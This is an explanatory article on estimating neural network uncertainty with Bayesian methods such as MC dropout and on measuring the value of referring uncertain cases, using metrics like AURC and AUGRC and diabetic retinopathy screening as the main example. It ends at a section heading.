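# Bayesian neural network uncertainty for medical referral and cautious robot and vehicle control

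## How a network's uncertainty is estimated and turned into caution

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, have a probability distribution instead of single fixed values. Where an ordinary network gives one answer for each input, a Bayesian network gives one for each plausible setting of the weights, and the spread among these answers is used to estimate how uncertain the prediction is. The idea dates from the early 1990s but became practical for large image networks only around 2015, when approximations that needed little computation appeared. Researchers then tried it in settings where a mistake could do serious harm and a safer option was available. For example, a clinic can send a doubtful scan to a specialist, a robot can slow down, and a car can ask its driver to take over.

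### From an uncertainty to an action

In each of these applications, the network returns a prediction and an uncertainty. A rule compares the uncertainty with a threshold or includes it in a cost function, and the system then answers, refers, slows or stops. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) describes this process for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can lead to blindness. The network takes a photograph of the retina and outputs a diagnosis and an uncertainty. If the uncertainty is below a threshold γ, the diagnosis stands without further review; otherwise the photograph goes to a medical expert. In driving, *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018) sets thresholds on the uncertainty of a network that steers from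 camera images, so that a high value alerts the operator.

A clinic can set such a threshold in two ways. It can fix γ itself, so that the number of referrals varies with the difficulty of the day's images, or it can fix the referral rate, the share of cases that go to a human, and refer the cases with the highest uncertainty. Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, suggest something close to the second, a priority list matched to a hospital's resources. A fixed referral rate uses only the order of the uncertainties, while a fixed γ uses their size, which is less reliable than their order.

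A robot often needs something more gradual than a threshold. Its planner compares candidate motions by their cost, and the uncertainty can enter there. A simple cost for moving at speed v would be

cost(v) = time lost at v + severity(v) × (p + kσ)

where p is the predicted probability of a collision at that speed, σ is the uncertainty of that prediction, and k sets how cautious the robot should be. As σ grows, fast motions become expensive and the cheapest speed falls.

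In every version, the loop works only if uncertainty tends to be high when the prediction is wrong. A correct diagnosis with high uncertainty wastes some of the expert's time, but a wrong diagnosis with low uncertainty is worse because no expert gets the chance to catch it, as Band and colleagues point out for missed disease.

### Why one softmax output can be confidently wrong

Most classifiers already output something that looks like a confidence. The last layer produces a score f for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

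pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

With two classes, the softmax reduces to p = 1 / (1 + exp(−f)), where f is the difference between the two scores. Because f comes from a single setting of the weights, p = 0.99 does not justify being 99% sure. Training constrains f where there are training data, and beyond them the function extrapolates. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates this with a sketch of a classifier with a single input. Outside the range of the training data, the fitted line is far from zero, so the softmax assigns a remote point to class 1 with probability 1, although nothing in the data supports this.

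Suppose four settings of a network's weights fit the training data equally well, but give an unfamiliar image scores of 6, −4, 9 and 1. The softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 0.998, 0.018, 1.000 and 0.731, which average 0.69. A network with only the first setting would report 0.998. Averaging the scores first gives a mean of 3 and a probability of 0.95, so the uncertainty is largely hidden unless each score is converted separately.

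Gal and Ghahramani also showed the effect on LeNet, a small convolutional network, which they trained on handwritten digits. They fed it an image of the digit 1 in twelve stages of rotation. It classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the rest as 7. For the images in the middle, the softmax outputs from 100 sampled versions of the network ranged over almost the whole interval from 0 to 1. They argued that when outputs vary this much, the natural response is to ask a person for the label.

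### The posterior over weights

Bayes' rule says how plausible each setting of the weights W is once the training data D are in:

p(W | D) = p(D | W) p(W) / p(D)

Here p(W) is the prior, the distribution over weights before any data, and p(D | W) is the likelihood, the probability that a network with weights W gives to the training labels. The result, p(W | D), is the posterior. To predict the label y of a new input x, a Bayesian network averages over it:

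p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W) p(W | D) dW

Kendall and Gal (2017) explain in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* that the posterior over a network's weights is hard to compute because the denominator in Bayes' rule, p(D), has no closed form. It is an integral over every possible setting of the weights, and even the fairly small networks that Filos and colleagues compared had about 2.5 million weights.

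Variational inference gets round the integral by turning it into an optimisation. One picks a family of simple distributions q(W) and looks for the member that maximises

L(q) = E_q(log p(D | W)) − KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the expected log-likelihood, which measures how well networks drawn from q explain the training labels on average. The second, which is subtracted, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the prior, E_q(log q(W) − log p(W)). It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard identity that L(q) equals log p(D) minus the divergence from q to the true posterior. Since log p(D) does not depend on q, raising L(q) moves q closer to the posterior, though how close it can get depends on the family of distributions from which q is chosen.

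Mean-field variational inference (MFVI) gives every weight its own Gaussian distribution, independent of all the others. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) introduced Bayes by Backprop, an influential way to train such networks with ordinary gradient methods. To sample a network, one draws a standard normal number ε for each weight and sets the weight to m + sε. Training learns both the mean m and the scale s for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters. If two weights can rise or fall together without harming the fit, the true posterior is a long diagonal ridge, and a distribution that treats the weights as independent can cover only a short stretch of it. Le Folgoc and colleagues note that MFVI tends to underestimate uncertainty for this reason.

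Most of the applied work uses an approximation called Monte Carlo (MC) dropout. Dropout is an older training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, which makes the network less likely to fit accidents of the training set. Gal and Ghahramani observed that switching off a unit amounts to setting a column of a weight matrix to zero, so random masks are random draws from a certain distribution q over weights. Using this q in L(q) and estimating the first term with a single mask for each training example gives the usual training loss under dropout. The divergence term becomes, approximately, the usual penalty on large weights, known as weight decay. Ordinary dropout training is therefore a form of variational inference. The posterior it approximates belongs to a deep Gaussian process, a layered Bayesian model that places probabilities directly on functions. MC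 dropout is practical because it can provide uncertainty estimates for a network already trained with dropout, without retraining it.

The usual baseline for comparison is the deep ensemble, a handful of ordinary networks trained separately from different random starting weights. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and the spread is the uncertainty estimate. Training compute grows in proportion to the number of networks.

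### MC dropout step by step

*Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig, Allken and colleagues, 2017) described a procedure that became the template for later medical studies. For a two-class task such as "diseased or healthy", it works as follows.

1. Train the network with dropout and weight decay in the usual way.
2. At test time, leave dropout on.
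3. Run the same image through the network T times, with a fresh random mask each time, and record the probability of disease pₜ from each pass.
4. Take the mean as the prediction: μ = (1/T) Σₜ pₜ.
5. Take the standard deviation as the uncertainty: σ = √( Σₜ (pₜ − μ)² / (T − 1) ).
6. Call the image diseased if μ exceeds 0.5 (or another chosen cut-off), and refer it if σ exceeds the threshold.

Three of their retinal photographs show the range of outcomes. For one diseased eye, every pass returned 1.0, so σ was 0. A second image had μ = 0.36 and σ = 0.14, and the network correctly labeled it healthy. A third had μ = 0.68 and σ = 0.27, and the network wrongly labeled it diseased. A σ threshold of 0.2 would have sent only the third to a doctor.

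The number of passes matters because μ is an estimate, with a standard error of σ/√T. For the third photograph, five passes would leave a standard error of about 0.12 in the mean, and a hundred passes about 0.03. Leibig and colleagues used 100 passes, which took under 200 milliseconds per image, while Band and colleagues used five per model. The delay hardly matters in a clinic, but it limits how many passes a moving vehicle can use.

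When the output is a quantity such as a distance or a steering angle, the spread of the passes is only part of the story, because the measurement may be noisy too. Kendall and Gal give the network a second output, an estimate sₜ² of the noise variance for that particular input, and add the two parts:

variance ≈ (1/T) Σₜ (yₜ − μ)² + (1/T) Σₜ sₜ²

where yₜ is the value predicted on pass t and μ is the mean of these values. Nobody has to label the noise. The network learns it from the ordinary training targets, because the loss function lets it discount a large error by predicting high noise but charges for doing so.

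### Two kinds of uncertainty

The two terms in that sum correspond to two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data, whereas aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, which more training data would not remove. In street scenes, Kendall and Gal found that aleatoric uncertainty rose at the edges of objects and far from the camera, where pixels would be hard to classify even with a perfect model. In one scene where their network failed to mark out a footpath, epistemic uncertainty was high but aleatoric uncertainty was not. They also argue that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data. In an example from Michelmore and colleagues, a network trained only on motorways will still return a steering angle for a dirt track, but its epistemic uncertainty should rise.

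For classifiers the split uses entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads over the classes. For two classes,

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum, log 2 or 0.693 nats, at p = 0.5. (A nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms.) Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, set out the decomposition, which for T passes reads

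H(μ) = (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ) + I

The left side is the predictive entropy, the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the expected entropy, the average of the entropies of the single passes, and represents the aleatoric part. The remaining term, I, is the mutual information between the label and the weights. It is the amount one would expect to learn about the weights from the true label, and is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. If all the passes agree, I is zero, because knowing the label would not help determine which of them is right.

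Take two images and four passes each. The first gets a probability of 0.5 every time. The second gets 0.02, 0.98, 0.03 and 0.97.

| | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Mean μ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Predictive entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Expected entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.116 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0 | 0.577 |
| Standard deviation σ | 0 | 0.55 |

The two images have the same predictive entropy. Every version of the network gives an uncertain prediction for the first image, as it might for a blurred photograph or a borderline case. For the second, each version makes a nearly certain prediction, but the predictions contradict one another. More training images like the second would probably resolve the disagreement, while a better photograph might reduce the uncertainty about the first.

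In any two-class task, predictive entropy cannot distinguish these two, because H(μ) depends only on the mean, μ. It is symmetric about 0.5 and falls steadily as μ moves away from 0.5, so ranking cases by predictive entropy is the same as ranking them by how close μ is to 0.5. We can also rank cases this way with a single softmax output, and sampling improves on that only to the extent that it moves the mean, as it did in the earlier example from 0.998 to 0.69.

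The standard deviation is similar to mutual information as a measure here. Smith and Gal showed that the variance of the softmax outputs is, up to a constant, the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information. For the second image, that term is 0.45 and the full value is 0.58. The choice of measure can reverse the order in which cases are referred. Of the last two retinal photographs above, the wrongly labelled one has the larger σ (0.27 against 0.14), but predictive entropy would refer the correctly labelled one first because its mean of 0.36 is closer to 0.5 than the other's 0.68.

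Over a whole test set, such reversals may matter little. Leibig and colleagues found that entropy and standard deviation worked about equally well as referral scores. Band and colleagues argue for using total uncertainty, since either kind can lead to a wrong diagnosis and a doctor can help with both. The distinction matters more when the two kinds call for different responses, such as when a developer is deciding which images to collect next or when the aim is to notice an unfamiliar scene. None of these measures catches an error when all the passes confidently agree on the wrong answer. If every pass gives a healthy eye a 0.99 probability of disease, predictive entropy is low, and so is mutual information, which can never exceed it, so the error is not flagged.

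### The dispute over dropout's Bayesian reading

All of this assumes that the spread across dropout masks carries information about the posterior, which a number of researchers doubt. Their simplest objection is that a posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates, but the dropout distribution need not. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that duplicating every item in the training set leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. This is because the training objective is an average over the data, which copies do not alter, and the dropout rate is chosen beforehand. Osband and colleagues call the lemma "somewhat contrived", and it holds the weight penalty fixed, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's derivation ties that penalty to the size of the dataset. Even with that link, the dropout rate would not change. Later methods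 tune the rate from the data, which helps but does not guarantee how closely the result approximates exact inference.

Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked out the spread for a network so simple that one can solve it by hand: K units whose weighted outputs add up to a prediction of some quantity with average value ȳ. With dropout rate d, the variance after training is

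K d (1 − d) ȳ² / (K(1 − d) + d)²

This formula includes neither the number of training examples nor the noise in the data. With K = 500 and ȳ = 10, it gives 0.05 for a dropout rate of 0.2 and 0.20 for a rate of 0.5. In Verdoja and Kyrki's experiments, the measured values were close to these, and raising the standard deviation of the training data from 1 to 10 changed them far less than changing the dropout rate did. The factor ȳ² also causes a problem, because larger predicted values automatically get larger uncertainties. Verdoja and Kyrki had encountered this in an earlier robotics project, and they suggest using dropout only in the inner layers when outputs vary widely.

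Le Folgoc and colleagues object that dropout gives probability to only a finite set of networks, at most 2 to the power P when each of P weights is either kept or set to zero. In a test problem with ten weights, they listed all 1,024 possibilities, and the function that had generated the data was not among them. They conclude that the method is essentially non-Bayesian. This seems right as a point about approximation theory, but it may be too broad as a practical complaint, since a deep ensemble of five networks also gives probability to only five sets of weights.

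The most recent test is more troubling for anyone using the estimates. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) fitted small networks to noisy samples from a known curve, with a gap in the middle of the data. They compared MC dropout with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian network whose weights they drew by a much more thorough sampling method. Both became more uncertain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the dropout spread stayed nearly constant. In a two-dimensional version with 10,000 training points and a hole in the data, the dropout network made large errors inside the hole, but its variance there was no higher than elsewhere. This contrasts with Gal and Ghahramani's demonstration on atmospheric carbon dioxide records, where the spread of one of their networks did widen away from the data. When Djupskås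 and colleagues pooled dropout networks from several random starts, the spread did widen in the gap, but the result is an ensemble, which requires training several networks.

The first two objections concern the size of the spread. They make it unwise to treat σ = 0.2 as having a fixed meaning, or to reuse a threshold on a network with a different dropout rate. They matter more in the robot's cost function above, because a higher dropout rate raises σ and so has the same effect as a higher k, whether or not the designer intended more caution. A clinic that refers the most uncertain fifth of its images needs only that σ be larger, within one network, for the cases that the network gets wrong. Verdoja and Kyrki's one-layer network has no input, so it provides no evidence about this. The flat spread in the 2025 experiments is relevant, because a large image classifier that behaved the same way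 would be useless for referral.

Whether large classifiers behave that way has to be tested, and Djupskås and colleagues ask for such tests before anyone interprets the spread as epistemic uncertainty. On retinal photographs, Leibig and colleagues found that σ was higher for wrong diagnoses than for right ones. They proposed referral as a minimal benchmark for uncertainty methods: the most uncertain cases go to a human, and accuracy on the rest is plotted as a referral curve to see whether it goes up. Filos and colleagues scored the same trained networks twice, once from a single output with dropout off and once from 100 sampled passes, so any difference in the value of the referrals came from the sampling alone. A good result in such a test applies to the kind of data tested and can fail on images from a different scanner or population.

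## Measuring what referral gains

To plot each point on a referral curve, researchers set aside a different share of the most uncertain test images and score the network on the rest. Suppose a network diagnoses 1,000 images and gets 100 wrong, an accuracy of 90%. If the 200 most uncertain images contain 60 of the errors, referring them leaves 800 images with 40 errors, an accuracy of 95%. The table extends this invented example to higher referral rates.

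| Referral rate | Images retained | Errors among them | Retained accuracy | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 100 | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 800 | 40 | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| 40% | 600 | 20 | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| 60% | 400 | 10 | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 200 | 4 | 98.0% | 2.0% |

An accuracy-rejection curve plots accuracy on the retained cases against the referral rate. A risk-coverage curve gives the same information by plotting selective risk, the error rate among the retained cases, against coverage, the fraction of cases retained.

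Either curve can be compared with two baselines, random referral and a perfect ranking. Referring 200 images at random would remove about 20 of the errors and leave 80 among the other 800, so accuracy would stay at 90% however many images went to the doctor. A perfect ranking would put all 100 errors at the top of the list, so retained accuracy would reach 100% once the clinic had referred 100 images. At a referral rate of 20%, the example network is halfway between the two baselines. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) gives real results for a network that sorts small photographs into 100 categories. The network's error rate was about 29% on all the photographs and about 6% on the half with the highest softmax confidence. A perfect ranking would have reached zero errors at 71% coverage.

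### One number for the whole curve

A clinic works at one referral rate and needs only one point on the curve. Researchers who compare methods usually want a summary over all rates, and the most common is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Sort N cases from most to least certain, and let eᵢ be 1 if the diagnosis in position i is wrong and 0 if it is right. The selective risk with k cases retained, and the AURC, are

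Rₖ = (e₁ + … + eₖ) / k

AURC = (1/N) Σₖ Rₖ

Lower values are better. If the errors lie evenly within each fifth of the ranking, the example network has an AURC of 0.038. Random referral would give 0.100, the overall error rate. Even a perfect ranking cannot reach zero, because the errors come back in as coverage approaches 100%. For an error rate r, Geifman and colleagues derive the approximate value for a perfect ranking and subtract it to get the excess AURC:

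AURC* ≈ r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

excess AURC = AURC − AURC*

With r = 0.1, AURC* is 0.005 and the network's excess AURC is 0.033. Subtracting AURC* was meant to make scores comparable between problems of different difficulty.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, recommended plain AURC as the main measure for any method that claims to detect a classifier's errors. But several of the same researchers now argue, in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), that AURC gives far too much weight to a few confident errors.

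The reason is in the formula. An error in position t is among the retained cases for every k from t upwards, and each time it adds 1/k to the selective risk. Its total contribution to AURC is

(1/N) × (1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/N)

With 1,000 images, an error in position 1 adds 0.0075 to the AURC and an error in position 500 adds 0.0007, about a tenth as much. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in a large population, AURC is an error rate in which each error is weighted by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of cases with lower confidence. The weights average 1. A case in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 4.6.

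If an error in position 500 of the example swaps places with the correct diagnosis in position 1, the AURC rises from 0.038 to 0.045, or by 18%, though only one error among a thousand images has moved. This large penalty can be defended, since no sensible threshold would catch an error with very high confidence. But Traub and colleagues found that AURC led to the wrong choice of method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. DeepGamblers, which trains the network to output a score for abstaining, had higher accuracy and ranked errors better than MC dropout with predictive entropy, yet MC dropout had the better AURC. A few confident errors caused this result, and they may not reflect a flaw in the network, because those photographs were ambiguous or mislabelled.

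Excess AURC has this problem too, and it does not remove the effect of accuracy, although it was designed to. Under random referral, AURC equals the error rate r, so excess AURC is −(1 − r) ln(1 − r). A network with a worthless uncertainty score therefore gets 0.095 if its error rate is 10% and 0.250 if it is 30%.

### What AUGRC changes

Traub and colleagues propose dividing by all the cases instead of only the retained ones. They call the result the generalised risk, and its average is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC):

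Gₖ = (e₁ + … + eₖ) / N

AUGRC = (1/N) Σₖ Gₖ

Generalised risk is the share of all patients who get a wrong diagnosis that nobody checks. In the example it is 10% without referral, 4% at a referral rate of 20%, and 2% at 40%. The AUGRC is the average of this risk over all referral rates. Here it is 0.025, or 25 unchecked wrong diagnoses per 1,000 images, compared with 50 for random referral and 5 for a perfect ranking. An error's contribution to AUGRC falls linearly with its position in the ranking, so the swap that raised AURC by 18% raises AUGRC by only 2%.

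The measure also splits into two familiar parts. Let a be the accuracy and A the failure AUROC, the chance that a wrong diagnosis has a higher uncertainty than a right one. (This differs from the AUC used for diagnosis, which compares diseased with healthy cases.) Then

AUGRC = (1 − A) a (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

In the example, a is 0.9 and A is 0.78. Raising either one while the other stays fixed always improves AUGRC, but Traub and colleagues show that this is not always true of AURC. They also ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and the top three changed on five of the datasets when they used AUGRC instead of AURC.

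AUGRC still averages over referral rates that no clinic would use, such as 90%. Traub and colleagues suggest taking the area over only the relevant part of the curve.

### Counting the expert's mistakes

All of these measures describe the network alone. Patients also depend on what happens to the referred images, and a doctor will get some of those wrong. If coverage is c and the expert is right on a share h of the referred cases, then

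overall accuracy = c × retained accuracy + (1 − c) × h

In the example with 200 referrals, an expert who is right on 92% of them brings overall accuracy to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.92, or 94.4%. An expert who is right on 75% brings it to 91%. The break-even point is 70%, because the network was right on 140 of those 200 images. If the expert is right on fewer than 70%, referral lowers overall accuracy, even though the curve still shows accuracy on the retained images rising to 95%.

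The benefit of referral depends on the expert's accuracy on the referred images, which may be well below their average. The model is uncertain about some images because they are blurred or borderline, and experts are likely to find these hard too. A study that assumes a perfect expert gives an upper limit on the benefit.

| Referral rate | Retained accuracy | Overall, expert 92% right | Overall, expert 75% right |
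|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 20% | 95.0% | 94.4% | 91.0% |
| 40% | 96.7% | 94.8% | 88.0% |
| 60% | 97.5% | 94.2% | 84.0% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 93.2% | 79.6% |

For simplicity, the table assumes that each expert is equally accurate at every referral rate. As more cases are referred, retained accuracy keeps rising, but overall accuracy peaks and then falls. Referring more cases helps only while the expert is more accurate than the network on the next cases to be referred. The network is right on 90% of the second 200 images, so referring them to the better expert adds four correct diagnoses. It is right on 95% of the third 200, so referring those to the same expert results in six fewer correct diagnoses.

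Random referral is a useful baseline here as well. If the better expert were right on 92% of any set of images, sending 200 at random would give 90.4% accuracy. So 0.4 of the 4.4 points gained in the example come from having a better reader look at a fifth of the images, and the other 4 come from the uncertainty estimate.

### A better model can look like better uncertainty

A second network makes only 50 errors in 1,000 images, but its uncertainty score is no better than chance. At a referral rate of 20%, it also has 95% accuracy on the retained images, which is the same accuracy it would have with no referral. The height of a referral curve depends on both the accuracy of the diagnoses and the quality of the uncertainty ranking, and only the rise from the curve's starting point is due to referral.

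This confusion is especially likely with Bayesian methods because averaging many sampled networks often improves the predictions themselves. Zhou and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that better predictions are the main benefit of ensembles, which they take to include MC dropout. Jaeger and colleagues saw a similar effect on the photographs in 100 categories when they replaced a convolutional network with a vision transformer, a newer and larger design. Accuracy rose from 73% to 92%. AURC fell about fivefold, from 0.077 to 0.014, but the failure AUROC rose only from 0.87 to 0.90.

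Reporting only failure AUROC has the opposite problem, because a method can raise this score by making the network less accurate. Suppose a change in training turns 50 correct diagnoses in the most uncertain fifth of the example's cases into errors. Accuracy drops to 85%, but failure AUROC rises from 0.78 to 0.85 because the new errors are easy to spot. AUGRC, however, gets worse, going from 0.025 to 0.030.

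Jaeger and colleagues found a real example with ConfidNet, an add-on network trained to predict the probability the classifier gives to the true class. ConfidNet had the better failure AUROC on both sets of photographs, but MC dropout made the classifier more accurate and had the lower AURC on both (0.067 against 0.073 with 100 categories). Accuracy without referral should therefore be reported next to any measure of ranking. It is better still to test both methods on the same trained weights, as Filos and colleagues did by turning dropout on and off, although the averaged prediction with dropout on can still differ from the single prediction with it off.

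Rounding can also weaken the softmax baseline. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, softmax outputs very close to 1 round to exactly 1, which erases the order among the most confident cases. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues found that this affected 82% of predictions and cut the failure AUROC of the plain softmax score from 0.95 to 0.86. A Bayesian method that beat the lower figure might have done so because of the rounding. With the rounding fixed, none of the more elaborate methods they tested beat the simple softmax baselines across the full range of datasets and shifts.

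### Accuracy can rise while missed disease stays

Accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed disease as one error each. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 people in the example have the disease, and that the network misses 30 of them and raises 70 false alarms. If the 60 errors that referral removes are all false alarms, retained accuracy still rises from 90% to 95%, the same accuracy as calling all 1,000 people healthy, even though all 30 missed patients go home undiagnosed.

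In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) compare ten rules for choosing which of 7,948 retinal photographs to refer, using a Bayesian network. Without referral, the network was 79% accurate and called 655 of the 1,777 photographs with serious disease healthy, or 37%. When 20% of the photographs were referred, the rule with the best accuracy on the rest (85%) was to refer those with the lowest top-class probability, but the network then missed 44% of the seriously diseased eyes it retained. The rule with the lowest miss rate (30%) used only disagreement about the serious grades, and it had the worst retained accuracy of the ten (83%).

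These miss rates also need to be compared with care, because each rule retains a different group of patients. Predictive entropy missed 40% of the serious cases it retained, against 30% for the best rule, but it referred 42% of all serious cases to a doctor, against 27%. Entropy therefore left about 413 serious cases missed and unreferred, and the best rule left about 390, a much smaller gap than the gap in miss rates. Both rules did far better than the 655 missed without referral, provided that the doctor recognises the disease in the referred cases.

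### AUC on the retained cases describes a different population

Many medical studies plot AUC instead of accuracy against the referral rate. AUC compares every diseased case with every healthy one, so removing cases changes which comparisons remain. For example, if four healthy people have scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.60, and four diseased people have scores of 0.40, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.90, the diseased person has the higher score in 13 of the 16 pairs, and the AUC is 0.81. Referring the four people whose scores are closest to 0.5 raises the AUC to 1. The network is no better than before at telling the remaining people apart, and it would be wrong to compare this AUC with another network's AUC on all patients.

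The AUC can also fall while accuracy rises. For example, a test set might have 100 healthy people, 90 with a score of 0.10 and ten with 0.55, and ten diseased people, nine with 0.60 and one with 0.05. With a cut-off of 0.5, accuracy is 90% and the AUC is 0.9. Referring the 19 people with scores near the cut-off raises accuracy to 99%. But the only diseased person left has the lowest score, so the AUC drops to 0. This example is extreme, but when a disease is rare, a high referral rate can easily leave the AUC dependent on a few diseased patients.

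To avoid this, a study can use the expert's decision for each referred case and report, for the whole population, how many diseased people the combined system found and how many healthy people it wrongly flagged as diseased.

### What studies report in 2025 and 2026

AURC is still the usual summary, often with the error rate at a few fixed coverages. *ShiftGuard* (2026), on image classification, reports failure AUROC, AURC and the selective risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on scientific reasoning, reports AURC and the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, reports a relative AURC and also examines how much coverage is possible at a given target risk, which is closer to how a hospital might state its needs. Toure and Stephens average the miss rate for serious disease,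 rather than the ordinary error rate, over all coverages.

AUGRC has been slower to spread. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) considers it but keeps excess AURC because the paper focuses on performance at low coverage, to which AUGRC gives less weight. The two measures ranked the paper's methods in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91, so the choice between them mattered less than in Traub and colleagues' benchmark. The paper also warns against treating excess AURC as independent of accuracy.

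*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) reports both AURC and AUGRC. Mutual information ranked errors less well on both measures than the variance of the predictions or the plain softmax confidence. The paper also reports missed disease as a share of all diseased cases. Of 3,574 images of malignant nodules, 14 got a suggestion that no biopsy was needed, and 708 went to a radiologist.

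AURC values from different papers are rarely comparable, even on similar tasks. The value depends on how the software handles tied scores and where it starts the curve. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) tests a model on five separate portions of its data and notes that pooling the predictions can give a noticeably different AURC from averaging the five results, because confidence was rescaled separately for each portion. Zhou and colleagues note that the usual AURC estimate is biased in finite samples, though the bias disappears as the test set grows.

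## Referring uncertain retinal images in diabetic eye screening

Diabetic retinopathy damages the small blood vessels of the retina and is a leading cause of blindness among working-age people in the developed world. Early treatment can prevent sight loss, so screening programmes photograph the retinas of people with diabetes, and trained readers examine the photographs. Most of the eyes are healthy. If a network could clear the easy images, readers could spend their time on the doubtful ones, which made screening an obvious place to test referral.

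### The five grades and the NHS minimum

Readers grade each photograph from 0 to 4. International guidelines recommend that patients with grade 2 or higher see an eye specialist, and most studies of referral split the five grades into two classes at that point. *Uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for robust diabetic retinopathy classification* (Jaskari, Sahlsten and colleagues, 2022) reports how common each grade is in two sets of test images. One set comes from EyePACS, an American telemedicine programme whose photographs became public through a competition on the data science website Kaggle. The other comes from a hospital district in central Finland.

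| Grade | Retinopathy | EyePACS | Finnish hospital data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 73.6% | 68.4% |
| 1 | Mild | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| 2 | Moderate | 14.7% | 8.2% |
| 3 | Severe | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| 4 | Proliferative | 2.3% | 0.2% |

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) sets a minimum of 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity for detecting sight-threatening retinopathy, which researchers usually define as grade 2 (moderate) or worse. Sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes that a test detects, and specificity is the share of the other eyes that it clears. Of 1,000 EyePACS photographs, about 193 show moderate or worse disease. A test that just met both minimums would miss 29 of these and raise 161 false alarms. Its accuracy would be 81%, about the same as that of a test that cleared every eye.

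### Dropout uncertainty as a referral score

Leibig and colleagues trained one network to detect any retinopathy and another to detect moderate or worse disease. They used the 35,126 training images from the Kaggle competition and held out a fifth to choose the final weights. Both networks had a dropout layer after every convolutional layer and started from the weights of JFnet, which had done well in the competition. The referral score was σ, the standard deviation over the dropout passes.

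On the 53,576 Kaggle test images, the network that detected any retinopathy was right about 87% of the time. When Leibig and colleagues referred the 20% of images with the highest σ, accuracy on the rest rose to at least 90%. Per 1,000 images, the network would make about 130 errors before referral and no more than 80 on the 800 retained. The 200 referred images would contain at least 50 errors, compared with about 26 in a random 200. Because the test set was so large, the gain over random referral was already clear when they referred fewer than 2% of the images.

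Most of their results are AUCs on the retained images. They also tested their networks on Messidor, a French collection of 1,200 photographs not used in training, and ran JFnet itself with dropout switched on.

| Network and test images | Disease to detect | No referral | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New network, Kaggle | Any | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
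| New network, Kaggle | Moderate or worse | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| New network, Messidor | Any | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| New network, Messidor | Moderate or worse | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |
| JFnet, Kaggle | Moderate or worse | 0.947 | 0.953 | 0.954 | 0.956 |

AUC rose at every step, although the retained images are an easier set than the full one. For moderate disease, JFnet without referral matched the new network after 20% referral. JFnet combines the photographs of a patient's two eyes, while the new networks process one eye at a time, so the extra photograph may have helped about as much as referring a fifth of the images to a reader.

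The networks met the NHS minimum on Messidor without referring any images. On the Kaggle data, they met it after referring between 0% and 20% of images, depending on the network and the task. These results cover only the images that were not referred.

### Which patients the network referred

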